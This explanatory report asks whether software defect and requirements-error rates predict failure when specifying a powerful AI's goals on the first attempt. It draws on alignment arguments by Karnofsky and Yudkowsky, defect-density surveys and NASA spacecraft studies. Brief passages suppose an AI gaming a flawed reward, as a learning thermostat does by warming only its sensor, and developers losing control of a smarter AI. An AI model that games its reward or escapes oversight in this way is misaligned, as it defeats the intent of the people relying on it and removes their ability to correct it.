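# Software defect rates as a base rate for specifying an AI's goals correctly on the first try

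## The argument and the terms it uses

A software defect is a flaw in a program, or in the statement of what the program should do, that can make the program do something unwanted. Large software systems almost always reach users with defects, even when competent people built them carefully and tested them for years. AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Some writers in the field treat this software record as evidence about a task nobody has yet attempted, which is giving a very powerful AI its goals when there may be only one chance to get them right. They reason that if programmers so rarely get a large program right the first time, whoever sets the AI's goals will probably get those wrong too.

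The argument needs a name for whatever tells an AI what to pursue. That could be a reward function (a formula that scores the system's behaviour during training), a written document that developers use in training, a set of examples or a formal objective. The term here for all of these is goal specification. With it, the argument runs:

1. Large software systems contain defects when people first run them.
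2. A goal specification for a very powerful AI is at least as hard to get right as a large program.
3. In a powerful enough AI, a single defect in the goal specification could cause an irreversible disaster.
4. There is no second attempt.
5. So the first attempt will probably fail.

The first premise is the only one about software, and the only one that anyone can check by counting defects. The second compares a familiar task with an unfamiliar one. The third and fourth are about a kind of AI that may not come to exist in the form the argument assumes.

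Premises 1 and 2 also support only the claim that the goal specification will contain *some* defect, while the conclusion depends on there being a fatal defect, meaning one that would by itself cause the irreversible disaster. Most defects in ordinary programs never hurt anyone, so calculating odds from the argument requires knowing both the number of defects and the share that would be fatal.

### Where the argument came from

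Holden Karnofsky, a critic of the alignment field, gave an early and unusually explicit version of the argument in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute expected that somebody would eventually build an AI far more capable than people, and that this AI would act to maximise a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each possible state of the world. It wanted to develop a theory of how to write a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably consistent with what humans want.

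In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AI and had a formal argument that the AI's utility function was Friendly. In this scenario, the institute believes the argument is airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. Karnofsky put the probability above 90% that switching the AI on would lead to a bad outcome, about as bad as an AI with no such safeguards would bring.

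That figure is a judgement, and Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for it. His intuition was that complex plans usually fail without a feedback loop. Here the planners would be betting the world on extrapolating from a complicated theory they had never tested by experiment.

To illustrate the worry, Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a cryptographer. Dai feared that a proof of a design's safety would turn out to be wrong, or would rest on a wrong formal definition of "safe". Both happen often with security proofs in cryptography, even after decades of work on how to do them. Dai expected a proof of Friendliness to be harder still, without decades to refine the technique. When another reader objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms seem to hold up better, Dai agreed and gave two reasons: testing eliminates incorrect algorithms, and correctness is easier to define than security.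 Dai considered Friendliness worse than security on both counts.

Karnofsky thought that the comment understated the danger, because errors could enter in more places than Dai had listed. The formal definition might not capture the values the programmers had in mind. Even if it did, those values might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the utility function might be fine but the AI's model of the world flawed, with the flaw showing only after the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. Karnofsky could take premise 3 from the institute under criticism, which held that even a small error would be enough for catastrophe.

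Karnofsky concluded that if specifying a goal in advance is hopeless, people should build "tools", programs that work out a recommendation and display it, as Google Maps displays a route, and should leave the acting to humans. Many later users of the argument do not share this conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered this part of the critique but did not address the 90% figure. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* relies heavily on premise 2. In it, Yudkowsky offers to take any proposed specification, press its designer to put the vague parts into mathematics, and then show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. He argues that a planning tool needs a specification too, because "just make suggestions" is still an English instruction that would have to be put into mathematics. By 2012, then, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed that specifying a goal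 correctly is extremely hard, but disagreed about whether any design could avoid the need to do it.

Ten years later, Yudkowsky stated premises 3 and 4 most bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. A critical try is one like this, whose failure would prevent any further attempt. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* makes the same point in programmers' terms by arguing that if an AI is much smarter than its developers, they may lose control of it before they can fix its "alignment bugs". The most recent full statement is Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, from May 2026. He contrasts building artificial superintelligence (ASI) with designing a toaster, where an engineer can build another if the first design has a flaw, and remarks that human programmers would accomplish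 far less if they could compile their code only once. Other alignment researchers dispute how much follows from having only one attempt, given what developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Learning to get things right first time* (2015) uses the comparison with software more constructively, proposing that people practise on code. It starts from the premise that people solve most problems by trial and error and have built their habits and institutions around it. That approach can work for making a system intelligent, but perhaps not for giving it good values. In the proposed exercise, participants would write or edit a program without running any part of it, study it as closely as they liked, and submit it once. Software companies might pay for the training, or a funder might offer cash prizes and turn the exercise into something like a team sport, leaving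 the contestants to discover which methods work.

One reader with long experience in the industry called the goal impossible for code of any complexity, because people cannot write non-trivial formal requirements without mistakes. Another thought the exercise trained the wrong skill, because engineers who can attempt a problem only once make it repeatable by simulating it, as the builders of missile defences do. Cotton-Barratt replied that simulation is a good way to get something right the first time, so it is not an argument against trying to.

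Cotton-Barratt also conceded that there are "important disanalogies" between programming and specifying values. Cotton-Barratt chose software as the training ground largely for convenience, since it offers an endless supply of complex challenges on which success is easy to assess. Cotton-Barratt expected the trouble with AI to be a failure to specify the right things in a complicated situation, which is different from what programmers normally mean by a bug. The claim that practice at programming helps with specifying values is weaker than premise 2, because two tasks can be alike enough for practice at one to help with the other without having the same failure rate.

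### A thermostat, and several ways for it to be wrong

Disputes about the argument often depend on which kind of mistake someone has in mind, and a small example helps to distinguish the kinds. Lempia and Miller (2009), in *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe the thermostat of an incubator for premature infants. Its program reads the air temperature and the upper and lower limits that a nurse has set, switches a heater on and off, and displays the temperature. The thermostat has two goals, which are to keep the infant at a safe and comfortable temperature and to cost as little as possible to manufacture. Lempia and Miller say that goals like these are not yet requirements, because they cannot be verified, do not contain enough information to build anything from, and frequently conflict.

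Suppose a programmer writes code for an incubator that handles every ordinary case but leaves the heater stuck on if a nurse changes the limits while it is running. That mistake in the code is a defect, and it has no effect until a nurse changes the limits at that moment. If the incubator then overheats, that is a failure, an occasion on which the running system does something unwanted. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides a standard vocabulary for this. It calls the underlying cause a "fault", which means much the same as "defect" here, and describes a fault as dormant until it puts the system into a bad internal state. Many of these bad states never cause a failure. A defect in delivered software that nobody has found is a latent defect. A program can contain hundreds of them and run for years, so a product's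 defect count can be very different from its failure count.

The mistake can also come before any code exists. In Lempia and Miller's walkthrough of the incubator, the nurse turns it on, the thermostat starts up and enters its normal mode, and the nurse then sets the temperature range. The nurse therefore has to be able to tell when the thermostat has reached normal mode, but their first list of what the system should display had no status indicator. That is a requirements error, a mistake or gap in the statement of what the system should do. A programmer who followed the first list perfectly would have delivered a thermostat without the indicator. Avižienis and colleagues would still count this as a failure, because by their definition a service fails if it departs from its specification or if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

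Engineers use different checks for these two kinds of mistake. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as showing that a product complies with each of its requirements, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. The thermostat without a status indicator would pass verification, but validation might catch the omission if a real nurse tried to use it. A subtler problem is that the program measures the air, while the goal concerns the infant. If the infant has a fever, the thermostat can keep the air within the limits all night and meet every requirement without achieving the goal.

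If the hand-written program were replaced with a system that learns by trial and error and earns one point for each minute that the air sensor reads within the limits, this reward function would be the system's goal specification. The reward would still depend on the air rather than the infant. An ordinary thermostat can only switch a heater, but a learning system with more freedom of action might also discover that warming only the sensor keeps the reading within the limits, and the reward function would score that as perfect performance. Verification could confirm that the computer awards points exactly as the designers specified, even though the specification itself is defective.

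For this reason, premise 2 is mostly a claim about requirements errors and validation, and the most relevant software evidence is about wrong or missing requirements more than coding errors. In these terms, Karnofsky's 90% covers more than requirements errors. A formal definition that misses what the programmers had in mind is a requirements error, but catastrophic values would pass even a perfect check against the programmers' wishes, and a flawed model of the world is not a defect in the goal specification. Someone could therefore accept Karnofsky's number and still think a fatal defect in the goal is much less than 90% likely.

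### Base rates, and who picks the comparison

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a group of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 95 of a team's last 100 programs crashed on their first run, the team's base rate for first-run crashes is 95%, and a sensible forecast for its next program starts from that figure. In 2023, Zach Freitas-Groff set out the case for forecasting this way and tried to apply it to advanced AI. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that, given equal skill, forecasts from past cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts from the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner later reported that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

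A base rate depends on the reference class chosen, and every event belongs to many classes. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. The starting estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines them. The figures for individual classes are further apart. The highest is 0.056% among extinction threats for which estimates exist, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, and 67% among species that met a newly arrived and more capable species.

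One of the classes, the rate of serious defects in consumer products, is close to the subject of this report. Freitas-Groff drew it from car recalls, drugs withdrawn from the market, recalled meat and the US standard for acceptable cancer risk. The figures run from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%, with a weighted average of 2.29%. They span more than nine orders of magnitude because they depend on which products are included and how serious a defect must be to count. Freitas-Groff lists the choice of severity threshold as a weakness of the class, along with the likelihood that product defects are quite different from AI misalignment.

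Critics call the resulting stalemate "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the reference class that suits it and the argument ends up where it would have been without data. Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, the range is itself informative, and the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number.

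Software poses the same choice. If the class is "new programs on their first run" and the outcome is "contains at least one defect", the base rate is close to 100%. If the outcome is instead "did irreversible damage", the base rate for the same programs is nearly zero. Both rates are correct, but the argument relies on the first, while its conclusion is about something closer to the second. Premise 3 asserts that the gap between the two is smaller for a powerful AI than for ordinary software. The software record can't show this, so support for the premise has to come from an account of what a powerful AI would do with a slightly wrong goal.

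### When failure is the default

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* distinguishes default-success from default-failure situations to explain why people can draw opposite expectations from the same uncertainty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking.) In a default-success situation, accidents are rare and usually require several independent things to go wrong together. Modern aviation is the standard example, where a crash might take bad weather, a communication failure and a pilot who skips part of the checklist. In a default-failure situation, any one of many problems is enough to cause failure. The essay's example is a program that does something its author has not done many times before. It fails on the first run, and fixing the first bug does not help because a second would have crashed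 it anyway.

Even when the parts are equally reliable, the probability of disaster depends heavily on whether it requires several failures together or only one. Suppose ten things might go wrong, each independently and with a probability of one in ten. The probability of disaster is one in a thousand if it requires three particular failures together, but about 65% if any one of the ten is enough.

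According to *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, failure is typically the default when people do something for the first time or when a competent adversary is trying to break the system, and advanced AI meets both conditions. The essay uses this to answer a common reply to pessimists, which is that people predict new technology badly and so nobody should be confident of disaster. That reply is reasonable only where success is the default. For example, a head of security who believes that the company's system is insecure should not be reassured to hear that nobody fully understands it.

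A commenter objected that the essay assumes the point in dispute. The commenter wrote that very high risk would obviously follow if past accidents with new technology were a good reference class for existential catastrophe, but that this is exactly what optimists doubt. The objection seems right, and the reply to it conceded that the essay alone should not convince a sceptic. The distinction helps people see what they disagree about, but placing AI on one side of it takes separate evidence, and the software argument is an attempt to provide some.

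How much it supplies depends on which stage of a program's life one compares with the critical try. A new program on its first run plainly belongs with the default failures, but few programs that matter stay in that state. Programmers run the code, watch it crash, fix it and run it again, and after many rounds it may work nearly all the time. Premise 4 rules out such rounds after a critical try but not before it, when developers can still train and test weaker systems, though how much those tests reveal about a stronger one is uncertain. If they reveal a fair amount, the better comparison is with the number of defects left in software on the day of delivery, after its makers have removed every one they could find.

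## Field counts of defects in delivered code

Researchers count the defects that people report after a program's release, because nobody knows all of its defects at delivery. They divide this count by the program's size to get its defect density, usually stated per thousand lines of code (KLOC). A 50,000-line program with 200 reported defects has a defect density of 4 per KLOC.

Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012), in *An Overview of Software Defect Density*, collected defect densities from 19 papers covering 109 software projects. The mean was 7.47 post-release defects per thousand lines of code, the median was 4.3 and the standard deviation was 7.99. At the median density, a program of 100,000 lines would have 430 defects found only after release.

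*Empirical Characterization of Software Quality*, Shah's 2014 doctoral thesis, gives a range of 0.05 to almost 50 defects per KLOC across projects, after excluding one with 120. A few projects with very high densities raise the mean, so the median is a better guide to a typical project. No project had a density of zero, which fits the argument's first premise, although researchers who study defects have little reason to pick a program without any.

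Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* (2004), quoted in Bugayenko's lecture slides *Defects Density*, gives an industry average of about 1 to 25 errors per KLOC in delivered software. Of the 109 projects, 89 fall within that range. McConnell also reports that Microsoft found about 10 to 20 defects per KLOC during in-house testing and had 0.5 per KLOC in its released products. He adds that cases with ten times the usual number of errors tend to go unreported, probably because nobody finishes such programs. Shah likewise suspects that publication bias skews the survey towards projects with fewer defects. If they are right, ordinary software has more defects per KLOC than the published averages.

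### Definitions, time and use

Two people can get different defect densities for the same program because one may include comments, blank lines or borrowed libraries in the line count while the other leaves them out. Almost none of the papers in the survey explained how they measured size, and few described how they counted defects. The choice of what to count as a defect can also change the density greatly. Bugayenko's slides list 40 to 227 issues per KLOC for six open-source projects on GitHub, roughly ten to fifty times the survey's median, but a GitHub issue can be a question or a feature request as well as a defect report.

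Lines of code are also an awkward unit. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, point out that a line of assembly language, which is close to the machine's instructions, is not comparable in function or complexity to a line in a high-level language. Some researchers therefore measure size in function points, which depend on the program's inputs, outputs and files. López-Martín (2019), in *Software Defect Density Analysis*, used this measure on an international database of projects, counting only defects from the first month of use. The median was 12.5 defects per 1,000 function points for new programs and 22 for enhancements to existing ones. Only 1,035 of the 8,261 projects in the database had any figure for delivered defects.

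The trade magazine eWeek reported a defect rate from a worldwide survey of software projects, but later had to multiply it by five because the research team had treated unanswered questions as zeros. The corrected figure, for 104 projects in their first 12 months of use, was 15 defects per 100,000 lines, or 0.15 per KLOC. That is still about a thirtieth of Shah and colleagues' median. Part of the gap may come from the 12-month limit, since Shah and colleagues tried to count every defect since a project's first release.

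The density of known defects tends to rise as a program ages. Apache Camel, an open-source tool for connecting programs to each other, had 17,618 lines and one known defect at its first release in July 2007, a density of 0.06 defects per KLOC. Shah found that five years later the density was 5.06. The density of Apache Lucene, a text-search library, rose from about 1 to almost 11 in less than five years. Both programs grew during this time, so many of the later defects were in code that did not exist at the start, but growth alone would not raise the density because it adds lines as well as defects. Shah concluded that either the quality of the programs had declined or cumulative density is not a reliable measure of quality. Across 47 projects in the wider survey, each extra year of age was associated with about 0.6 more known defects per KLOC, although age accounted for only 14% of the variation.

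People also find more defects in programs they use more. Derek Jones, who studies evidence about software engineering, complains in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) that most data on faults include no measure of use, so the reported faults "just magically appear". *Programming using genetic algorithms*, a post on his blog, applies this to a study that had found low defect densities in climate models. The study compared them with programs that included the Apache web server, which millions of people were in effect testing. A climate model tends to run at a single site, and its correct output is hard to determine. The post suggests that the climate models had few known defects because hardly anyone could have noticed them.

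Some of these problems raise the count and others lower it, but the effects of time and use matter most for the argument about AI. A count taken soon after delivery is close to what someone would know at a critical try, and it can be far below the actual number of defects. For example, Camel's single known defect in 2007 was a very poor guide to what its users were about to find.

### Do larger programs have fewer defects per line?

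Larger projects in the survey had lower defect densities. The mean was 8.63 defects per KLOC for the 88 projects with up to 400,000 lines, 3.3 for the 15 projects with between 400,000 and 2 million, and 0.38 for the five with more than 2 million. Shah suggests that large projects have to put serious effort into testing, while small ones often neglect it.

Larger programs tend to have a lower defect density but more defects in total. Shah fitted a line to the logarithms of density and size and found a slope of −0.341. On that line, a program ten times as long has about 46% of the density and so about 4.6 times as many defects. The fit is loose, since size accounts for 22% of the variation in the logarithm of density.

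The lower defect density of longer programs may be partly an artefact of the arithmetic. Suppose that people find five defects in every program, whatever its length. A 1,000-line program then has a density of 5 per KLOC and a 10,000-line program has a density of 0.5, only because the same five defects are divided by more lines. In 1997 the software researcher Jarrett Rosenberg made this criticism of studies that compared modules, the separate parts of a program. Malaiya (2000), in *Module Size Distribution and Defect Density*, considers the criticism flawed. If the number of defects does not grow with length, longer modules really do have fewer defects per line.

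Malaiya's reply works if the counts are complete. It is less convincing for reported defects, because the number of reports may depend on how many hours people spend looking. A large program whose testers and users find only a fraction of its defects will then appear less defective than it is. Errors in measuring size have a similar effect. Counting libraries or blank lines makes the same program look larger and less defective, and the survey could not correct for this.

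In *The Impact of Module Attributes on Project Defect Density*, Shah and Morisio (2012) divided 54 projects by origin and then grouped the projects of each origin by size.

| Projects | Average size of small projects (lines) | Defects per KLOC | Average size of large projects (lines) | Defects per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 4,350 | 4.55 | 40,984 | 1.2 |
| Open-source | 28,639 | 6.15 | 285,061 | 1.22 |
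| Closed-source | 12,240 | 4.67 | 437,029 | 1.6 |

The larger projects had lower defect densities in all three rows, but "large" means something different in each. Large student projects were closer in length to small open-source projects than to large open-source projects, yet they had about a fifth of the small open-source projects' density. Length alone cannot explain that difference, but a plausible explanation is that student programs usually have few users to find the defects. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because there were only three large student projects.

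There may also be a real reason for short pieces of code to have high densities. Malaiya proposes that the density of a module with *s* lines is

*D*(*s*) = *a*/*s* + *b* + *cs*.

The term *a*/*s* covers defects that come with having a module, such as a wrong assumption about what another module will do. A short module has as many of these as a long one, so they add more to its density. The constant *b* covers mistakes that are equally likely on every line, and *cs* covers mistakes that become more likely as a module grows, because each instruction can interact with more others. The formula gives high densities for very short and very long modules and the lowest density in between. One set of 362 modules written in Ada fits this pattern, with 5.4 defects per KLOC in the shortest group, 1.8 in modules of 161 to 250 lines and 8.3 in the longest group.

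If Malaiya is right about the first term, multiplying an average density by the length of a short text would underestimate its defects. This matters when using defect densities to estimate the odds that a goal specification is correct, since the specification may be short but depend on many assumptions about the world.

### How low the count can go

Automated scans give lower figures than most reports from users. Coverity, which sold a tool for finding defects without running the code, reported 0.59 defects per KLOC for open-source programs and 0.72 for commercial ones in its *2013 Coverity Scan Open Source Report*. These figures count what the tool flags. It can detect that a program uses memory after freeing it, for example, but not that the program lacks a status indicator it should have had. The scans therefore miss most requirements errors, which the second premise is mainly about.

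The flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle is the usual example of how few defects a large program can have. In *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), the journalist Charles Fishman reported that the last three versions each had one error in 420,000 lines of code. That is about 0.002 per KLOC, less than a thousandth of Shah and colleagues' median. The last 11 versions had 17 errors in total.

About 260 people worked on the Shuttle software, with a budget of $35 million a year, or more than $80 a year per line of code. The Shuttle first flew in 1981, so by 1996 they had learned from 15 years of flights and the years of development before them. Each new version changed part of a program that they had already corrected many times. The Shuttle shows that people can make a large program almost free of known defects, but its record is poor evidence about a first attempt.

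### Most failures come from a few defects

Defect density counts every defect equally, but a small minority of defects cause most of the problems users encounter. Edward Adams of IBM showed this in 1984, using data that few researchers have had since. IBM charged customers by machine use, so Adams could relate the problems they reported to how long they had run the software.

Adams treated each defect as causing problems at its own characteristic rate. Some caused trouble often and were found early in the software's life, while many more caused trouble so rarely that a typical customer would never encounter them. In the failure histories of nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime. Adams advised the typical customer against installing every available fix once the code had been in use for hundreds of months, because fixes can introduce new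 errors and most of the remaining defects were unlikely to cause that customer any problem. Jones cautions that the data set is tiny, although it remains one of the few of its kind that are public.

The mixture of rates also explains why testing has diminishing returns. A month of tests will almost certainly reveal a defect that causes a failure every ten hours, but almost certainly miss one that causes a failure every thousand years. In large systems, the failure rate after *t* hours of testing and repair falls roughly as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, rather than exponentially, as it would if all defects had the same rate. Doubling the testing time therefore only halves the failure rate. To get a system that runs for 10,000 hours between failures, people have to test it for at least about that long.

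Adams's result is mostly reassuring about AI. If goal specifications resembled IBM's programs, a specification could contain hundreds of defects, none of them likely to do much harm. But how often a defect causes failures depends on how people use the system. The incubator's heater defect could stay dormant for years and then cause overheating every night once nurses began adjusting the limits as part of a new routine. A powerful AI would probably face situations that its developers had not tested, where a defect that was almost harmless during testing might constantly cause failures.

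Defects also cluster in particular parts of a program. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, studied two releases of a telephone switching system, with samples of 140 and 246 modules. One fifth of the modules contained about 60% of the faults that testers found before release. Faults found after release were even more concentrated. In the earlier release, 10% of the modules, making up 12% of the code, contained all of these faults. In the later release, 10% of the modules contained 80% of them.

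Fenton and Ohlsson found that the modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest afterwards. In the two releases, 93% and 77% of the pre-release faults were in modules that had no later faults. Fenton and Neil suggest this could be because testers worked through some modules thoroughly, removing nearly every fault, and barely examined others. If so, a module's pre-release fault count would reflect how thoroughly it was tested, and a low count would be no reason for confidence. Fenton and Ohlsson could not check this because they had no data on testing effort.

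Later evidence supports the clustering but not the reversal. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated the analysis on more than 18,000 faults from five releases of another telecommunications product. One fifth of the modules contained between 63% and 80% of the pre-release faults. Modules with many faults before release also tended to have many afterwards, and modules with no faults after release had contained at most 26% of the pre-release faults. An earlier replication on consumer products had found much the same. The 2013 study lacked data from operation and had to treat faults from the final on-site tests as post-release faults, but more data could only have strengthened its result on this point.

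So a developer cannot safely infer from a long list of corrected faults whether the code is now clean or still faulty. In the five releases, the number of lines in a module was also a poor predictor of how many faults it had.

### The surge of 2026

Until recently, the number of known defects in old software depended on how much attention people could give it. In 2026, AI tools greatly reduced the human effort needed to search for defects. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities (defects that an attacker could use) that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

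Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) by Krebs on Security. Microsoft attributes the high number to language models. Its main products are decades old and have more than a billion users, so few flaws should have been left to find if time and use were enough to expose nearly all defects.

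Some of the new vulnerabilities are presumably in new code, but many of these defects had probably been there for years, since programmers are unlikely to have suddenly become twice as careless. The older densities were therefore probably too low, at least for security defects. The yearly totals don't show by how much, because they leave out other kinds of defect and don't include the number of lines of code.

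Defects can remain in software after they are found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of a public ledger of flaws that the AI company Anthropic had found with its models. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

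Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, so a few defects again seem to cause most of the harm. Clubic also reported that the exploited share stayed about the same during the surge. If the total more than doubled and the share did not change, the number of exploited vulnerabilities must also have more than doubled, so the extra defects were not all harmless.

Adams's result is also less reassuring when software faces attackers. Adams's rates describe defects that customers run into by accident. An attacker looks for the rare input that triggers a defect and can then supply it repeatedly, so a defect that would cause one accidental failure in a thousand years can cause one today. An AI that searched hard for ways to score well under a flawed reward function could likewise trigger a flaw that would rarely come up by accident, even without hostile intent.

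### Defects in code that AI writes

AI systems now write a good deal of software, and researchers have begun to measure its defects. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, and more often contained unused elements and leftover debugging code. It also had more high-risk security vulnerabilities, while the human-written code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain.

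The security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models a set of 80 coding tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. The resulting code contained a security flaw in 45% of cases. Veracode chose tasks in which a known kind of flaw was possible, so the figure does not mean that 45% of all AI-written programs are insecure. It is also a share of tasks, so it can't be compared with a defect density per KLOC. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and AI coding has improved greatly since then, so they are better evidence of a distinct pattern of defects in AI-written code in 2025 than of its defect rate now.

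An engineer at Amazon's cloud computing division argues in *It's time to be right* (2026) that defects will limit the usefulness of AI agents more than lack of ability will. The engineer offers no measurements, but separates how often an agent makes mistakes from how serious they are. An agent that makes frequent small mistakes can still be useful for summarising an email about a football league. If its mistakes are rare but serious, only experts who can find and repair them will get much value from it. The engineer wants benchmarks to record the severity of failures, because a model that solves a task once in ten attempts may have been wrong in subtle and consequential ways in the other nine.

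## Errors in requirements

Most defect counts combine coding mistakes with requirements errors, although requirements errors are the closer parallel to a mistaken goal specification. To find out how common requirements errors are, researchers have to trace each defect to its origin. Much of the published work that does this covers spacecraft, partly because NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) keeps a database of reports on problems its spacecraft had in testing and in flight.

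### Voyager and Galileo

In 1993 Robyn Lutz of JPL published an analysis of software errors on the Voyager probes to the outer planets and the Galileo mission to Jupiter. Engineers had found the errors late in development, during integration and system testing. According to The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, a blog summary of the study, 87 of the errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

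Lutz traced these errors from the fault in the program to the human error that produced it, then to the flaw in the project's working methods that made the human error likely. Suppose an incubator overheats because its program treats a Celsius sensor's readings as Fahrenheit. The program fault is the missing conversion, and the human error is the programmer's false belief about the sensor. The process flaw might be that nobody sent the programmers the sensor's documentation.

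In about half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software performed a required function incorrectly. In others, an operation was missing, often a check that incoming data were plausible. Some faults were wrong values in a condition or limit, such as the temperature at which a heater should switch off, and 73% of faults of this type were safety-related. The rest were interface faults, in which the software interacted incorrectly with another part of the system.

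The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the software developers and another team, often the systems engineers, and rarely from poor communication within a team. For the other faults, the main human error was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind. At the third step, Lutz found that projects had not documented hardware behaviour and had not written down interface specifications or passed them on, so the programmers worked from incomplete information and false assumptions about the environment their software would run in.

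Lutz also found that safety-related errors tended to originate in inadequate requirements, while other errors more often originated in the design. Only a tiny share of the defects in Adams's data on IBM products did much harm, but Lutz's comparison suggests that the dangerous share is higher among requirements errors than among software defects in general.

The evidence for this comes from only two missions, and "safety-related" covers effects much milder than the loss of a spacecraft. The sample also includes only errors that survived until late testing. Tests of individual parts can catch many coding mistakes but not missing requirements, so requirements errors are probably overrepresented. That should not greatly affect the comparison between dangerous and harmless errors, since both survived the same earlier tests.

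The study quotes safety engineer Nancy Leveson's list of assumptions that are often false for control systems. They include the assumptions that the specification is correct, that people can realistically predict the environment the software will run in, and that they can specify the right behaviour for all possible circumstances. Anyone who expects to specify an AI's goals correctly on the first attempt is making much the same assumptions.

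One partial remedy, which Lutz recommends, is to write requirements for "defensive design". These require the software to check its inputs and specify how it should behave under unexpected conditions, which gives some protection in situations that no other requirement covers. A goal specification could similarly require an AI to stop and ask when it meets something unfamiliar, but it would have to define "unfamiliar", and that definition could be wrong.

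### Requirements that nobody had written

As The Morning Paper notes, the engineers found the Voyager and Galileo errors before anyone had to rely on the software, so in that sense their process worked. Developers of a powerful AI could also test weaker systems before a critical try. Errors that remain after such testing are more relevant to the argument. Lutz looked for these in later work with Inés Carmen Mikulski, also of JPL.

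Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied seven spacecraft that NASA had launched between 1989 and 1999. Operators of these spacecraft file a report whenever the system behaves differently from what they expect. Lutz and Mikulski selected the 189 reports in the most critical category and looked at how engineers had responded to each. In 145 cases the engineers changed something other than the flight software, such as an operating procedure or the software on the ground. The other 44 reports concerned the flight software:

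| Response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Corrected the code only | 15 |
| Added a new requirement | 11 |
| Corrected the design logic | 9 |
| Repaired an earlier patch | 2 |
| Sent a contingency command that already existed | 1 |
| Decided against the fix because of cost and schedule | 1 |
| Not yet classified | 5 |

All 11 new requirements added something that the original requirements had not covered, and none corrected an old one. Seven dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, for example, drifting debris interfered with the system that worked out its position in space, and on another, two redundant units both failed, which overflowed a message queue. The other four compensated for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned.

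Lutz and Mikulski infer that testing had been effective at removing incorrect requirements. A tester can compare the software's behavior with the requirement and notice that the result is absurd, but has nothing to check when a requirement is missing. Lutz and Mikulski also found it hard to see how different development methods could have prevented these 11 cases, because the circumstances were so subtle, rare or unexpected. They still recommend more analysis of hazards and failure scenarios, since most of the gaps concerned rare events with serious consequences.

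Eleven cases on seven spacecraft is about 1.6 per spacecraft. This is one of the few figures that nearly fit the argument about AI, because it counts serious gaps that remained after careful people had tested a system as thoroughly as they could. It is a minimum, because it includes only gaps exposed by events in flight. However, some of the 11 may not be requirements errors. If a solar panel breaks after launch, the original requirements may have been adequate for the spacecraft as launched.

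Engineers could still repair these gaps after launch. In six incidents, a safe mode or another form of fault protection had already taken over when the anomaly occurred. Engineers then worked out what was missing and sent new software by radio. When Deep Space 1, one of the seven spacecraft, lost the sensor it used to determine its orientation, they reprogrammed its camera to do the job. The spacecraft record supports the claim that important requirements will be missing on the first attempt, but it also shows that people can add a missing requirement while they still control the system. The argument's fourth premise is that they would have no such opportunity with a powerful AI.

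*Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), also by Lutz and Mikulski, examines 463 test reports from the two Mars Exploration Rovers, which reached Mars in 2004. Of these reports, 218 led to changes in the flight software, and 46 of those changes added a missing requirement or completed an incomplete one. Many of the gaps involved timing or start-up, where one component depended on another in a way nobody had noticed. For example, one component had to wait for a motor to finish its first movement.

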